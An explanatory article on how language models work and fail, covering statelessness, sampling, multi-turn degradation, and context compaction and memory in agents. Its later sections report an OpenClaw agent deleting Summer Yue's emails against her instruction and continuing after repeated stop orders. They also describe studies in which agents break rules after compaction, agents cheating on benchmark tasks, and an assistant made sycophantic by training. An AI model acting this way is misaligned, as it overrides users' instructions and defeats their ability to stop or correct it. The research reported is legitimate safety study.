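# How statelessness, sampling, training cutoffs and overconfidence shape the failures of language models

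## What happens in a single call to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how it turns input into output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and offer them through chat assistants and through agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

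Four properties of language models cause many of their failures. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next. It usually picks its words partly by chance. Its training text ends at a fixed date. It often answers confidently when it is unsure. Following one short question from the user's screen to the reply helps show where each property comes from.

### From the screen to the model

*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, includes the question "What is Latin for ant?" with the options (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera and (C) Formicidae. Suppose someone sees this question in a quiz app and asks the app for the answer.

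Before each call, ordinary software around the model combines the user's question with other text to form the model's full input. Engineers call this software the harness, and it also runs the model's tools and stores the conversation history. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that calls the model and determines when to stop, but it also includes a broader use in which the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense is convenient for tracing failures.

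In the ant example, the harness adds a single instruction, to answer with only the letter of the correct option. Standing instructions like this form the system prompt, which the developer writes and users normally do not see. Chat apps have much longer system prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of the company's models, is several thousand words long and covers topics as different as the company's products and the dosing of children's medicines. The harness sends the instructions and the question to the servers where the model runs, along with the model's name and a limit on the length of the reply. This request and the model's reply make up one call.

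A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to Krishnamurthy's *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). For Claude, a token corresponds to about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, and the ant question with its instruction comes to 60 tokens. A model that receives "apple" as one token has no direct representation of its five letters, as Krishnamurthy points out, and can learn the spelling only from training texts that spell the word out.

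The context window is the text a model can read in one call, up to a set number of tokens. OpenAI counts both the input and the reply toward that limit. An August 2024 version of its GPT-4o model has a window of 128,000 tokens. Anthropic lists 1 million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters of English, for each of its four current models. Text that the harness leaves out of the call can affect the reply only if training left some trace of it in the weights.

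### From tokens to a reply

The servers now run the tokens through the model. They use the weights to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, with higher scores for entries that would better continue the text. A short calculation then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this step with invented numbers for a customer-service agent. The text so far has three tokens ("refund", "order", "please"), and the vocabulary has only four possible continuations: looking up the order (64 percent probability), escalating the case (20 percent), asking a clarifying question (14 percent) and denying the request (2 percent). The model scores these continuations using the numbers it has computed for the last position in the text. Those numbers also reflect the earlier tokens, because a mechanism called attention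 mixes information from earlier positions into later ones. In a companion example, 44 percent of the mixture for the last position comes from "order", 31 percent from "refund" and 25 percent from the last position itself. A real model repeats this mixing through many layers and scores tens of thousands of possible continuations.

The serving software, not the weights, determines how the next token is chosen. It can always take the most likely token, in which case the agent looks up the order every time. Or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Then the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the rest. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens.

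The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. (The servers keep intermediate results for the earlier tokens to save work.) Each step produces only one token, so a sequence of 20 tokens takes 20 separate choices. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of that length, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Each chosen token stays in the input for later choices, so an odd word early in a reply can affect everything after it.

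The loop stops when the model generates a token that marks the end of its reply, or when the reply reaches the length limit. Anthropic's documentation includes an example of the shortest possible case. In a version of the ant question for the older Claude Opus 4.5, the programmer supplies the opening of the reply, "The answer is (", and sets the limit to one token, so the model returns "C" after a single pass through the loop. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 gives the same one-letter answer but uses 32 output tokens, because it first generates working text called "thinking". Anthropic leaves this text blank in the response unless the programmer asks for a summary. The same loop generates the thinking tokens, and they count towards the same limit.

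Some replies are requests to use a tool, for example to run a search or open a file. The model generates the request in an agreed format, but it cannot run the tool itself. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A single question from a user can lead to dozens of calls.

### How training sets the weights, and why they then stay fixed

The weights in that computation come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text, 1 to 20 trillion tokens by Krishnamurthy's estimate, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with Hamlet. If the model strongly predicts "the" after "to be or not to", the adjustment makes "the" less likely and "be" more likely. After pretraining, the model can continue many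 kinds of text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question rather than, for example, follow it with more questions.

That tendency comes from post-training, which covers all training after the next-token stage and shapes how a model answers, often by rewarding preferred outputs. In one common method, people rank two or more replies to the same prompt, and training then makes replies like the higher-ranked ones more probable. Other methods reward answers that pass a program's check. Post-training can change a model's manner in large and unintended ways. CSET describes a change to ChatGPT's post-training in April 2025 that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic, so OpenAI had to return to an earlier version and revise what it was rewarding.

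After release, the loop uses the same weights in every pass. If a user tells the model that it has the Latin for "ant" wrong, the correction becomes part of that conversation's text but does not change the weights.

Developers could keep training a model while it is in service, and researchers are working on ways to do so. Cost is the most familiar obstacle. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) says retraining a leading model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) says most agents run on frozen models because continual updates are costly and complex. Training on new material can also damage what a model already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes developers as facing a dilemma between this and outdated knowledge.

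A less obvious reason is administrative. A released model gathers benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Cell Learning* that these all apply to one exact file. Any ordinary change to the weights produces a different file, and the checks have to start over. They rank this reason above the cost of computing. Their own method is meant to avoid the problem, so they have an interest in ranking it highly, but commercial practice does show how much customers value a model that doesn't change. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, for example, the weights behind a given model name never change, and an updated version gets a new name.

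### Where the four properties enter

A language model is stateless between calls. When the reply to the ant question is complete, it goes back to the harness, and the model keeps no record of it. If the user then types "And for bee?", the harness has to send the first question and its answer again, or the model has nothing to connect the new question to. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes how an agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes in tomorrow.

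Randomness enters when the next token is sampled from the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the computation before this step is deterministic as long as the weights, the input and the numerical conditions on the servers are the same. Whoever runs the model can switch sampling off, although server conditions can still cause small differences between runs.

The training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data, is set before the first call. It hardly matters for a question about ants, but it matters a good deal for a question about who holds a public office or which version of a program is current. Because the weights are fixed, the gap between what the model learned and the present grows for as long as the model stays in use.

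No separate step in the loop makes a model answer confidently. The loop must always produce a next token, but that token can be the first word of "I don't know". How likely those words are depends on training. The harness also affects whether a model can express doubt. If it includes an instruction to reply with a single letter, a model with no grounds for choosing would still return A, B or C. When the question is open-ended, a model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Anthropic includes acknowledging uncertainty in the description of honesty that informs Claude's training.

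Statelessness, sampling and the cutoff are features of how developers build and serve a model, and a programmer can largely establish them from the documentation. The fourth property, confident answering, is learned behaviour that varies between models, so the only way to find out how a particular model behaves is to test it. Two models with the same loop and the same cutoff may differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know", and a developer can alter this tendency by revising post-training without changing the other three properties.

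### The model and the product around it

Most people use language models only through products, which may remember users' names, search the web and give the right date. The model itself does none of this unaided. Hugging Face treats model, harness and product as separate because two products built on the same model can feel completely different when their harnesses are designed differently.

A model has no clock, so software inserts the current date and time into the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The prompt also states that the model's reliable knowledge ends with May 2026, and it describes events from the following weeks. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and on 1 July it restored access. According to the prompt, Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". A user of the chat app who asks about the suspension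 can therefore get a correct answer that comes from the prompt rather than from training. A programmer who sends the same question directly to the same weights does not get this notice, because, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains, updates to the apps' prompts do not apply to direct access.

Memory works in a similar way, with the product storing notes and adding them to later calls as text. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that by August 2026 memory was on by default in Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, with a list of remembered topics that users can edit or delete. With search, the harness fetches pages and adds them to the context window.

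A product can switch models without the user choosing to. Requests to Claude Fable 5 on some sensitive topics go to Claude Opus 5 instead, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The software that serves a model can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic says it may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, among other parts, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a model starts to behave differently but its name hasn't changed.

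Explaining why an assistant failed requires distinguishing these layers. If a chat app gives the wrong date, the harness may have failed to supply the right one. But when the same model is called directly with no date in its input, no harness is involved, and a wrong date comes from weights that stopped changing months before.

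## No memory between calls: how a conversation is rebuilt each time

A chat with a language model seems continuous because the chat software sends the model the earlier conversation with every new message. That text includes the model's own replies, with markers showing who wrote each message. Some services store the transcript so that the developer has to send only the new message, but the model still receives the whole conversation.

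### The cost of sending everything again

Suppose that each turn, a message and its reply, adds 500 tokens. After 20 turns the transcript is 10,000 tokens long, but the model has processed the earlier turns again each time. It processed 500 tokens in the first turn, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the twentieth, for a total of 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens. In general, n turns of t tokens come to t × n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the total. Forty turns would take 410,000 tokens. Each call also includes the system prompt, and one of 5,000 tokens would add another 100,000 over the first 20 turns.

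Providers reduce this computation by caching. For each position in the text, the servers compute a set of numbers that later positions use through attention. These numbers depend only on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so if a new call begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server can load the stored numbers and start computing at the first new token. In the 20-turn example, it would compute about 10,000 positions instead of 105,000.

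A cache does not give the model a memory, because the servers could recompute everything in it from the text. If the provider deletes the cache, the next reply takes longer and costs more, but the model has the same information as before. If the harness leaves a message out of the next call, the model does not have access to that message, even if the numbers computed from it are still stored. Changing one early word makes the cache useless from that word onward, because all the later numbers depend on it.

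### What the transcript loses and what it keeps

Anything the model computes but doesn't write as text is lost when the call ends. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of a secret word and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Unless the word appears in the text that the harness sends back to the model, there is no secret word after the first reply. In each later call, the model generates an answer that fits the game so far, and it chooses the word only when it "reveals" it.

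Text that did enter the transcript stays there whether it is right or wrong. A mistake in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later one, and the model tends to treat it as established and build on it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call this context pollution. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and three turns later asks for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in the input, the model reuses the UMAP code's distance measure, which causes a bug. Without that reply, it writes correct code.

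### Instructions that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known measurement of what this does to a conversation. It was first released in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) later named it an outstanding paper. The researchers split about 600 instructions from existing tests into short pieces. In one school maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. When the problem is split, the first message contains only the question of how long he needs to get ready, and the numbers follow one message at a time. The other tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents.

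A second language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the team gave each model the original instruction in a single message. As a control, they gave each model all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 percent lower when models received the pieces one at a time. When they received all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, they kept 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the one-at-a-time version, because a model could answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt.

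Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, which let them separate the loss into lower aptitude and lower reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly what it achieves in its best runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. A model's average on ten instructions could fall from 90 to 60 in either way. It might now solve six instructions in every run and the other four in none, which is a loss of aptitude. Or it might still be able to solve nine, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, which is a loss of reliability.

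The results were much closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent, and good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. However, the definition of aptitude is generous. On tasks with only right or wrong answers, a model needs only about two successes in ten runs to get full marks at the 90th percentile, so it can lose most of its successes on a problem without losing any measured aptitude.

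In the transcripts of the code and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses then stay in the input. Answers also grew longer, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than correct programs from single-message runs, which suggests that models were patching old attempts when they needed to start afresh.

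In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction into just two messages widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. But neither of the two models tested on translation got noticeably worse when each turn supplied two more sentences of a German document, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. Splitting a task across messages seems to hurt only when each new detail can change the whole answer.

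The obvious remedy is to remind the model of what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tried two versions of this on four of the tasks. One repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, and the other restated everything once at the end.

| Average score | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn | Pieces repeated every turn | Pieces restated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
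| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Restating at the end recovered 44 to 52 percent of the loss, but no one in a real conversation knows in advance which turn is the last. Repetition at every turn is more practical and recovered 31 percent for the smaller model and 18 percent for the larger one. (The paper's text gives 15 to 20 percent.) The list and the final restatement both give the model every piece in one message, yet the restatement scores 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is the text that comes before the restatement, including the model's own failed answers.

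Simpler fixes did little. A sentence in the system prompt warning GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and inviting it to ask questions, raised its average from 59.1 to 60.2. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it had the full instruction. When the instruction came in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. One different token in an early turn can change the rest of a conversation.

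### Whether newer models do better

The models in the original study date from 2024 and 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models in early 2026 and found that the drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because, according to the article, the new drop was measured against the bulleted list, and the older models' drop against that baseline was about 36 percent.

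Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They used four of the six tasks and put the pieces in a logical order, which ought to make the conversations easier to follow. GPT-5.2 averaged 91 percent when given the full instruction and 48.5 percent when given it in pieces. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which generates long reasoning before it answers, fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent. The much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 percent with the pieces, higher than GPT-5.2.

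*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the fairest comparison across generations because it tests old and new models on all six tasks under the same conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost slightly more than GPT-4o. These are absolute losses, so they are not directly comparable with the 39 percent. Within the study, Luna's loss is 29 percent smaller than GPT-4o's. The gap has narrowed for the best models of 2026, but by much less than their scores on single-message tests have risen.

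The problem also affects systems that answer from retrieved documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same design to 750 questions that each require several facts. It found a widespread gap, although some systems lost much of their score when the question was reworded into clues, before any conversation began.

### Competing explanations for the gap

To test whether earlier replies do the damage, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply from the model with the single word "Acknowledged", and generated the last reply again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The average gain across all tasks was only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 when the task was to call software functions but fell by 0.133 in programming, perhaps because a program often builds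 on code from an earlier turn.

Some of those rescued failures would have succeeded on any second try. To check for this, the team took 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B and compared blanking the old replies with simply regenerating the last reply. Blanking still scored 0.358 higher, so the old replies were doing harm in those cases. In another experiment, the team blanked one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. In 48 percent of those with right-or-wrong answers, blanking a single reply turned the failure into a success. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor guide to whether blanking it would help.

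Liu and colleagues blame ambiguity. In their view, a model that receives a fragment has to guess what a typical user would mean, and the simulated user never objects when the guess is wrong. They gave GPT-4o-mini a tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, and its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. When another model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 73.9, so forgetting is not the main difficulty. Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because the information needed is missing from the conversation. It is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn every piece is in the input, and the bulleted-list control shows that models can nearly always use the pieces when the input contains nothing else.

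Training has closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models of 3 to 14 billion weights to wait or ask when details were missing. They then gave two copies of the same model the same problem, one with all the details in a single message and one with the details spread over a conversation, and trained the second to match the first's token probabilities. This closed 75 to 100 percent of the gap on maths problems. The training conversations had the same artificial form as the test, so the result does not establish how such models would do with real users, who contradict themselves and change their minds. It does show that much of the loss is a learned habit of answering too soon. A stateless model has to reread its earlier guesses, but training affects how many guesses it makes and how heavily it relies on them.

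A simpler method is to tell the model which messages matter. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) scored each of the user's earlier messages for relevance to the task and added the scores to the transcript. This improved results in all nine combinations of model and task, although all three models were from earlier generations.

### Why a model can miss text that is still in its window

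The conversations in Laban and colleagues' test stayed under 20,000 tokens, and most fitted within 8,000, so they were far from filling the window. Longer inputs add a further difficulty because attention divides a fixed total weight among all the positions in the text. If one relevant token gets 100 times as much weight as any other, it receives half of the total among 100 other tokens but only about 1 percent among 10,000. Real models have many layers and can learn to concentrate attention more sharply, but a longer text still contains more material that competes with the relevant passage, and some of it will look similar.

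A document's position in the conversation also affects how often models cite it. In the summarising task, the simulated user supplied new documents at each turn, and the earlier ones stayed in the input. By the eighth turn, 20 percent of the models' citations went to documents from that turn, 13 percent to documents from the first, and 8 percent each to documents from the second and third.

Models that accept the same amount of text differ widely in how well they handle very long inputs, so the size of a context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it. The MRCR v2 benchmark tests whether a model can pick out the right one of several similar items in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a commentary from March, lists scores for the version with eight such items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent at 1 million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4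 scored 36.6 percent on inputs between about half a million and 1 million tokens. Newer models have since replaced all three.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants that handle both text and images still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as it gets longer. GPT-5 was right on 76 of 100 cases in all three conversation states tested. The small open models Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B deteriorated sharply even before any text left the context window. So a long conversation need not make a strong model much less accurate.

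Prohibitions are especially vulnerable in a long conversation. A rule such as "never delete files" usually appears once, near the start, and every turn adds text that competes with it. If one reply breaks the rule and nobody objects, the transcript then contains an example of breaking it, which later replies may follow. The evidence above is indirect because it concerns documents and task details, not prohibitions. A harness can repeat the rule in each new message, but Laban and colleagues' results with repetition suggest this would only partly help. When an action must never happen, it is safer for the harness to block it.

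### Asking a model why it did something

Many models generate thinking text before they reply, and later calls may not include it. Huang and colleagues report that coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard reasoning and tool results or move them out of the context window. A product's harness and the provider's rules determine what it sends back, and those rules can differ between models.

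Suppose a coding agent deletes a file and the user asks why. If the earlier reasoning is gone, the transcript shows the deletion but not the reasoning behind it. The model generates a reason that fits the transcript, as a colleague might after reading the log. That reason may well be right, because the user's instructions often make it obvious. But when two reasons fit equally well, the model has no record of which one led to the deletion.

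Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service agent sometimes asks a clarifying question only because of a random draw during sampling. The transcript doesn't record that draw, so a model asked to explain the question is likely to give a sensible reason for something that was partly luck.

Sending the model's earlier reasoning back gives it more information, but that reasoning is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A log of the exact input, tool calls and output, recorded at the time, is better evidence in an incident investigation than an explanation the model generates afterwards.

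### What statelessness makes easier

A bad conversation leaves no trace in the model, so a user can abandon it completely. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result into a new conversation. This keeps the requirements without the failed attempts. In everyday chats, a restart often loses little. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4 percent of the messages in real multi-turn conversations could stand alone, and that keeping only the latest exchange often gave replies about as good as keeping the full history. Deleting the whole history lowered quality substantially, so a user who starts again has to carry over whatever still matters.

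Statelessness also lets developers reproduce the input to a failure exactly. They can save the full text of a call, send it again months later to the same weights, and change one sentence to see whether it caused the failure. Li and colleagues' experiments with blanked replies depend on this. If the model learned from each conversation, a second run would start from a different model. The outputs can still vary, even when the input is identical. When the team ran 60 of its strongest single-reply edits three times at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

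The same design keeps users separate. A call contains only what the harness puts into it, and a conversation does not change the weights, so one customer's text cannot reach another customer through the model during ordinary use. It could still reach them if the harness attaches the wrong transcript, or if the provider trains a later model on customers' conversations. A company that wants to keep its data private therefore has to examine how the provider stores and reuses transcripts.

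## Summaries and stored notes as substitutes for memory

A transcript that grows with every turn eventually reaches the limit of the context window. Coding agents reach it quickly, because every file they open and every test they run adds text. Developers make up for the missing memory in two ways. Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so the same task can continue. Stored memory consists of notes kept outside the model, which the harness inserts into later calls, including those in new conversations. Neither changes the weights, so a wrong note is easier to correct than a wrong fact learned in training.

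### Compaction step by step

The harness counts tokens as the conversation grows and starts compaction when the count passes a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. *Compaction*, part of the guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives 90 percent as the default. Some services also let the developer request compaction at a chosen moment (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*).

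A model then writes the summary, usually the same model that is doing the task. It receives the history followed by an instruction to summarise it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, instructs the model to include what has been done, which files are changing, what comes next, and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Anthropic and OpenAI can also run this step on their own servers. OpenAI returns the result as an encrypted item, so a developer cannot read it to check whether it still contains a given rule.

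Summaries stay short even when the history is long. Cim, Topcu and colleagues measured this with four open models in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). The average summary was 981 tokens for a history of about 2,000 tokens (48 percent of the original) and 3,015 tokens for a history of about 98,000 (3 percent). The models also produced a different summary each time they received the same conversation and instruction, and the differences grew with the length of the history. Two runs of the same task can diverge because their summaries kept different facts.

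Some harnesses avoid this variation with a mechanical compactor, which applies fixed rules and needs no model. It might delete old tool results and cut each tool call to one line.

Next, the harness assembles the new input. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) writes this input as (I, m, last k interactions), where I is the system prompt and the task instruction, m is the summary, and the last k interactions are kept word for word. Harnesses differ in what they put in I. OpenCode's default keeps the system prompt but not the user's first message, so a rule in that message survives only if the summary restates it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-reads up to five recently modified files after compaction, but Anthropic says that files over 5,000 tokens come back only as file paths. Rules tied to particular folders are also summarized rather than kept word for word, and Anthropic advises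 moving any rule that must persist to the project's main instruction file.

The new input may also include a notice about the missing text. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compares several of these notices. The one in Pi, another open-source coding agent, states only that a summary has replaced the earlier history. Claude Code's notice adds that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent Hermes precedes each summary with a warning to treat it as background and "NOT as active instructions".

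When the input fills up again, the process repeats. The second summary then covers the first summary and whatever happened since.

### Stored memory step by step

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, combines compaction with stored notes. *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, in the newsletter codepointer, explains OpenClaw's code. As a session nears compaction, the harness makes an extra call, which the user does not see, instructing the model to write anything worth keeping to MEMORY.md or to a file for that day. The model selects what to save and may write nothing.

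OpenClaw automatically loads these files into future sessions. It also loads files about the assistant's personality and the user's preferences. When one of those is too long, OpenClaw cuts the middle.

Loading every note works only while there are few of them. With a larger store, the harness can search for notes that resemble the user's latest message, or the model can request a search through a tool. Either way, an outdated note looks like a current one unless it has a date or source.

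### The case of Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". According to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on and then sending three orders to stop in three minutes, while the agent continued to run commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

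Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "it lost my original instruction" in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to Yue. Yue's own account leaves some doubt, however. Yue had searched the agent's files for instructions to be proactive and deleted them before the incident, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying, "Maybe I missed something". An overlooked note would be an error of stored memory. The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after later orders to stop.

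The agent then apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise could affect later sessions only if the harness stored it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their agent reviewed a mailbox and suggested deletions, with instructions not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

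The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8 percent). This makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it cannot establish what happened in the real inbox.

### How often a rule survives, and what follows when it does not

Wang and colleagues also planted 15 different instructions in long histories, and summaries kept 17 percent of them on average. The test was severe because the team had stitched many of the histories together from separate conversations. Each chat history combined about 128 conversations, so a rule from the first could easily look irrelevant by the end. But summaries also did badly on 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of those.

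In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents act differently after losing a rule. Each test begins with a rule, continues with routine work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. In one, company policy forbids email to outside addresses, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30 percent of cases. When Chen gave them no rule, they took the same actions in 47 percent of cases, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

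Three other models then judged whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 compacted cases. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where the summary contained it and in 40 percent of the 63 where it did not. Another test, with GLM-5.1, rules out the length of the conversation as the cause. GLM-5.1 always followed the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule in 60 percent of cases, but it never did so after Chen put the rule back into that same summary.

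The quality of the summary mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. A company that tests only the agent can therefore miss a weakness in the model that writes its summaries.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, compared with 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Nothing in a model's training would indicate a spending limit that its input does not mention. However, 30 percent is not an estimate for ordinary products, because Chen set a very tight length limit for the summaries. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent.

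### Why benchmark scores barely register the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on longer and more realistic work. They ran four models in OpenCode on tasks from three benchmarks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding command-line programs without their source code, and training small language models. When they lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, the average number of compactions per run rose from at most two to 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

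Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers but stayed about the same on the programs. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled its context window, so its results provide little evidence either way. The experiment used only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per task and setting, so it could have missed small effects.

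Yet the summaries left out many rules during the same work. The program tasks came with three rules against cheating: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though OpenCode explicitly instructs models to include constraints. Across models, the average ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began.

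The test with a person steering used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions, and another pass checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work (such as pausing for review between stages), and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone.

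Benchmark scores miss this because a typical benchmark sets one goal at the start, has no user who adds instructions later, and lets the agent save files. After compaction, the agent can open its half-finished program and work out what it is building, but it cannot learn from the program that a user wanted to review each stage or had asked it to leave a certain folder alone. The score depends on whether the finished program works, so an agent could ignore both instructions and still pass every test. The sixfold difference is between summaries. Salle and colleagues did not measure how often agents in the real sessions went on to break the instructions they had lost, so the effect on users' work could be larger or smaller.

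### Losses over repeated compactions

A rule that drops out of one summary normally stays out, because each summary is built from the previous one. If a rule survives each compaction with probability p, and the losses are independent, it survives n compactions with probability p^n. For p = 0.95 and n = 10, this is about 0.60. After 28 compactions, the average for GPT-5.3-Codex at the lowest threshold, it would be about 0.24.

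Real losses are less regular. In the program tasks, 69 percent of the rules survived the first summary. If every summary had carried the same independent risk of dropping a rule, fewer than 3 percent would have survived the tenth, but 36 percent did. One reason is that these figures average models that rarely drop rules with one that nearly always does. Another may be that a rule is easier to carry forward from a short summary than from a long history.

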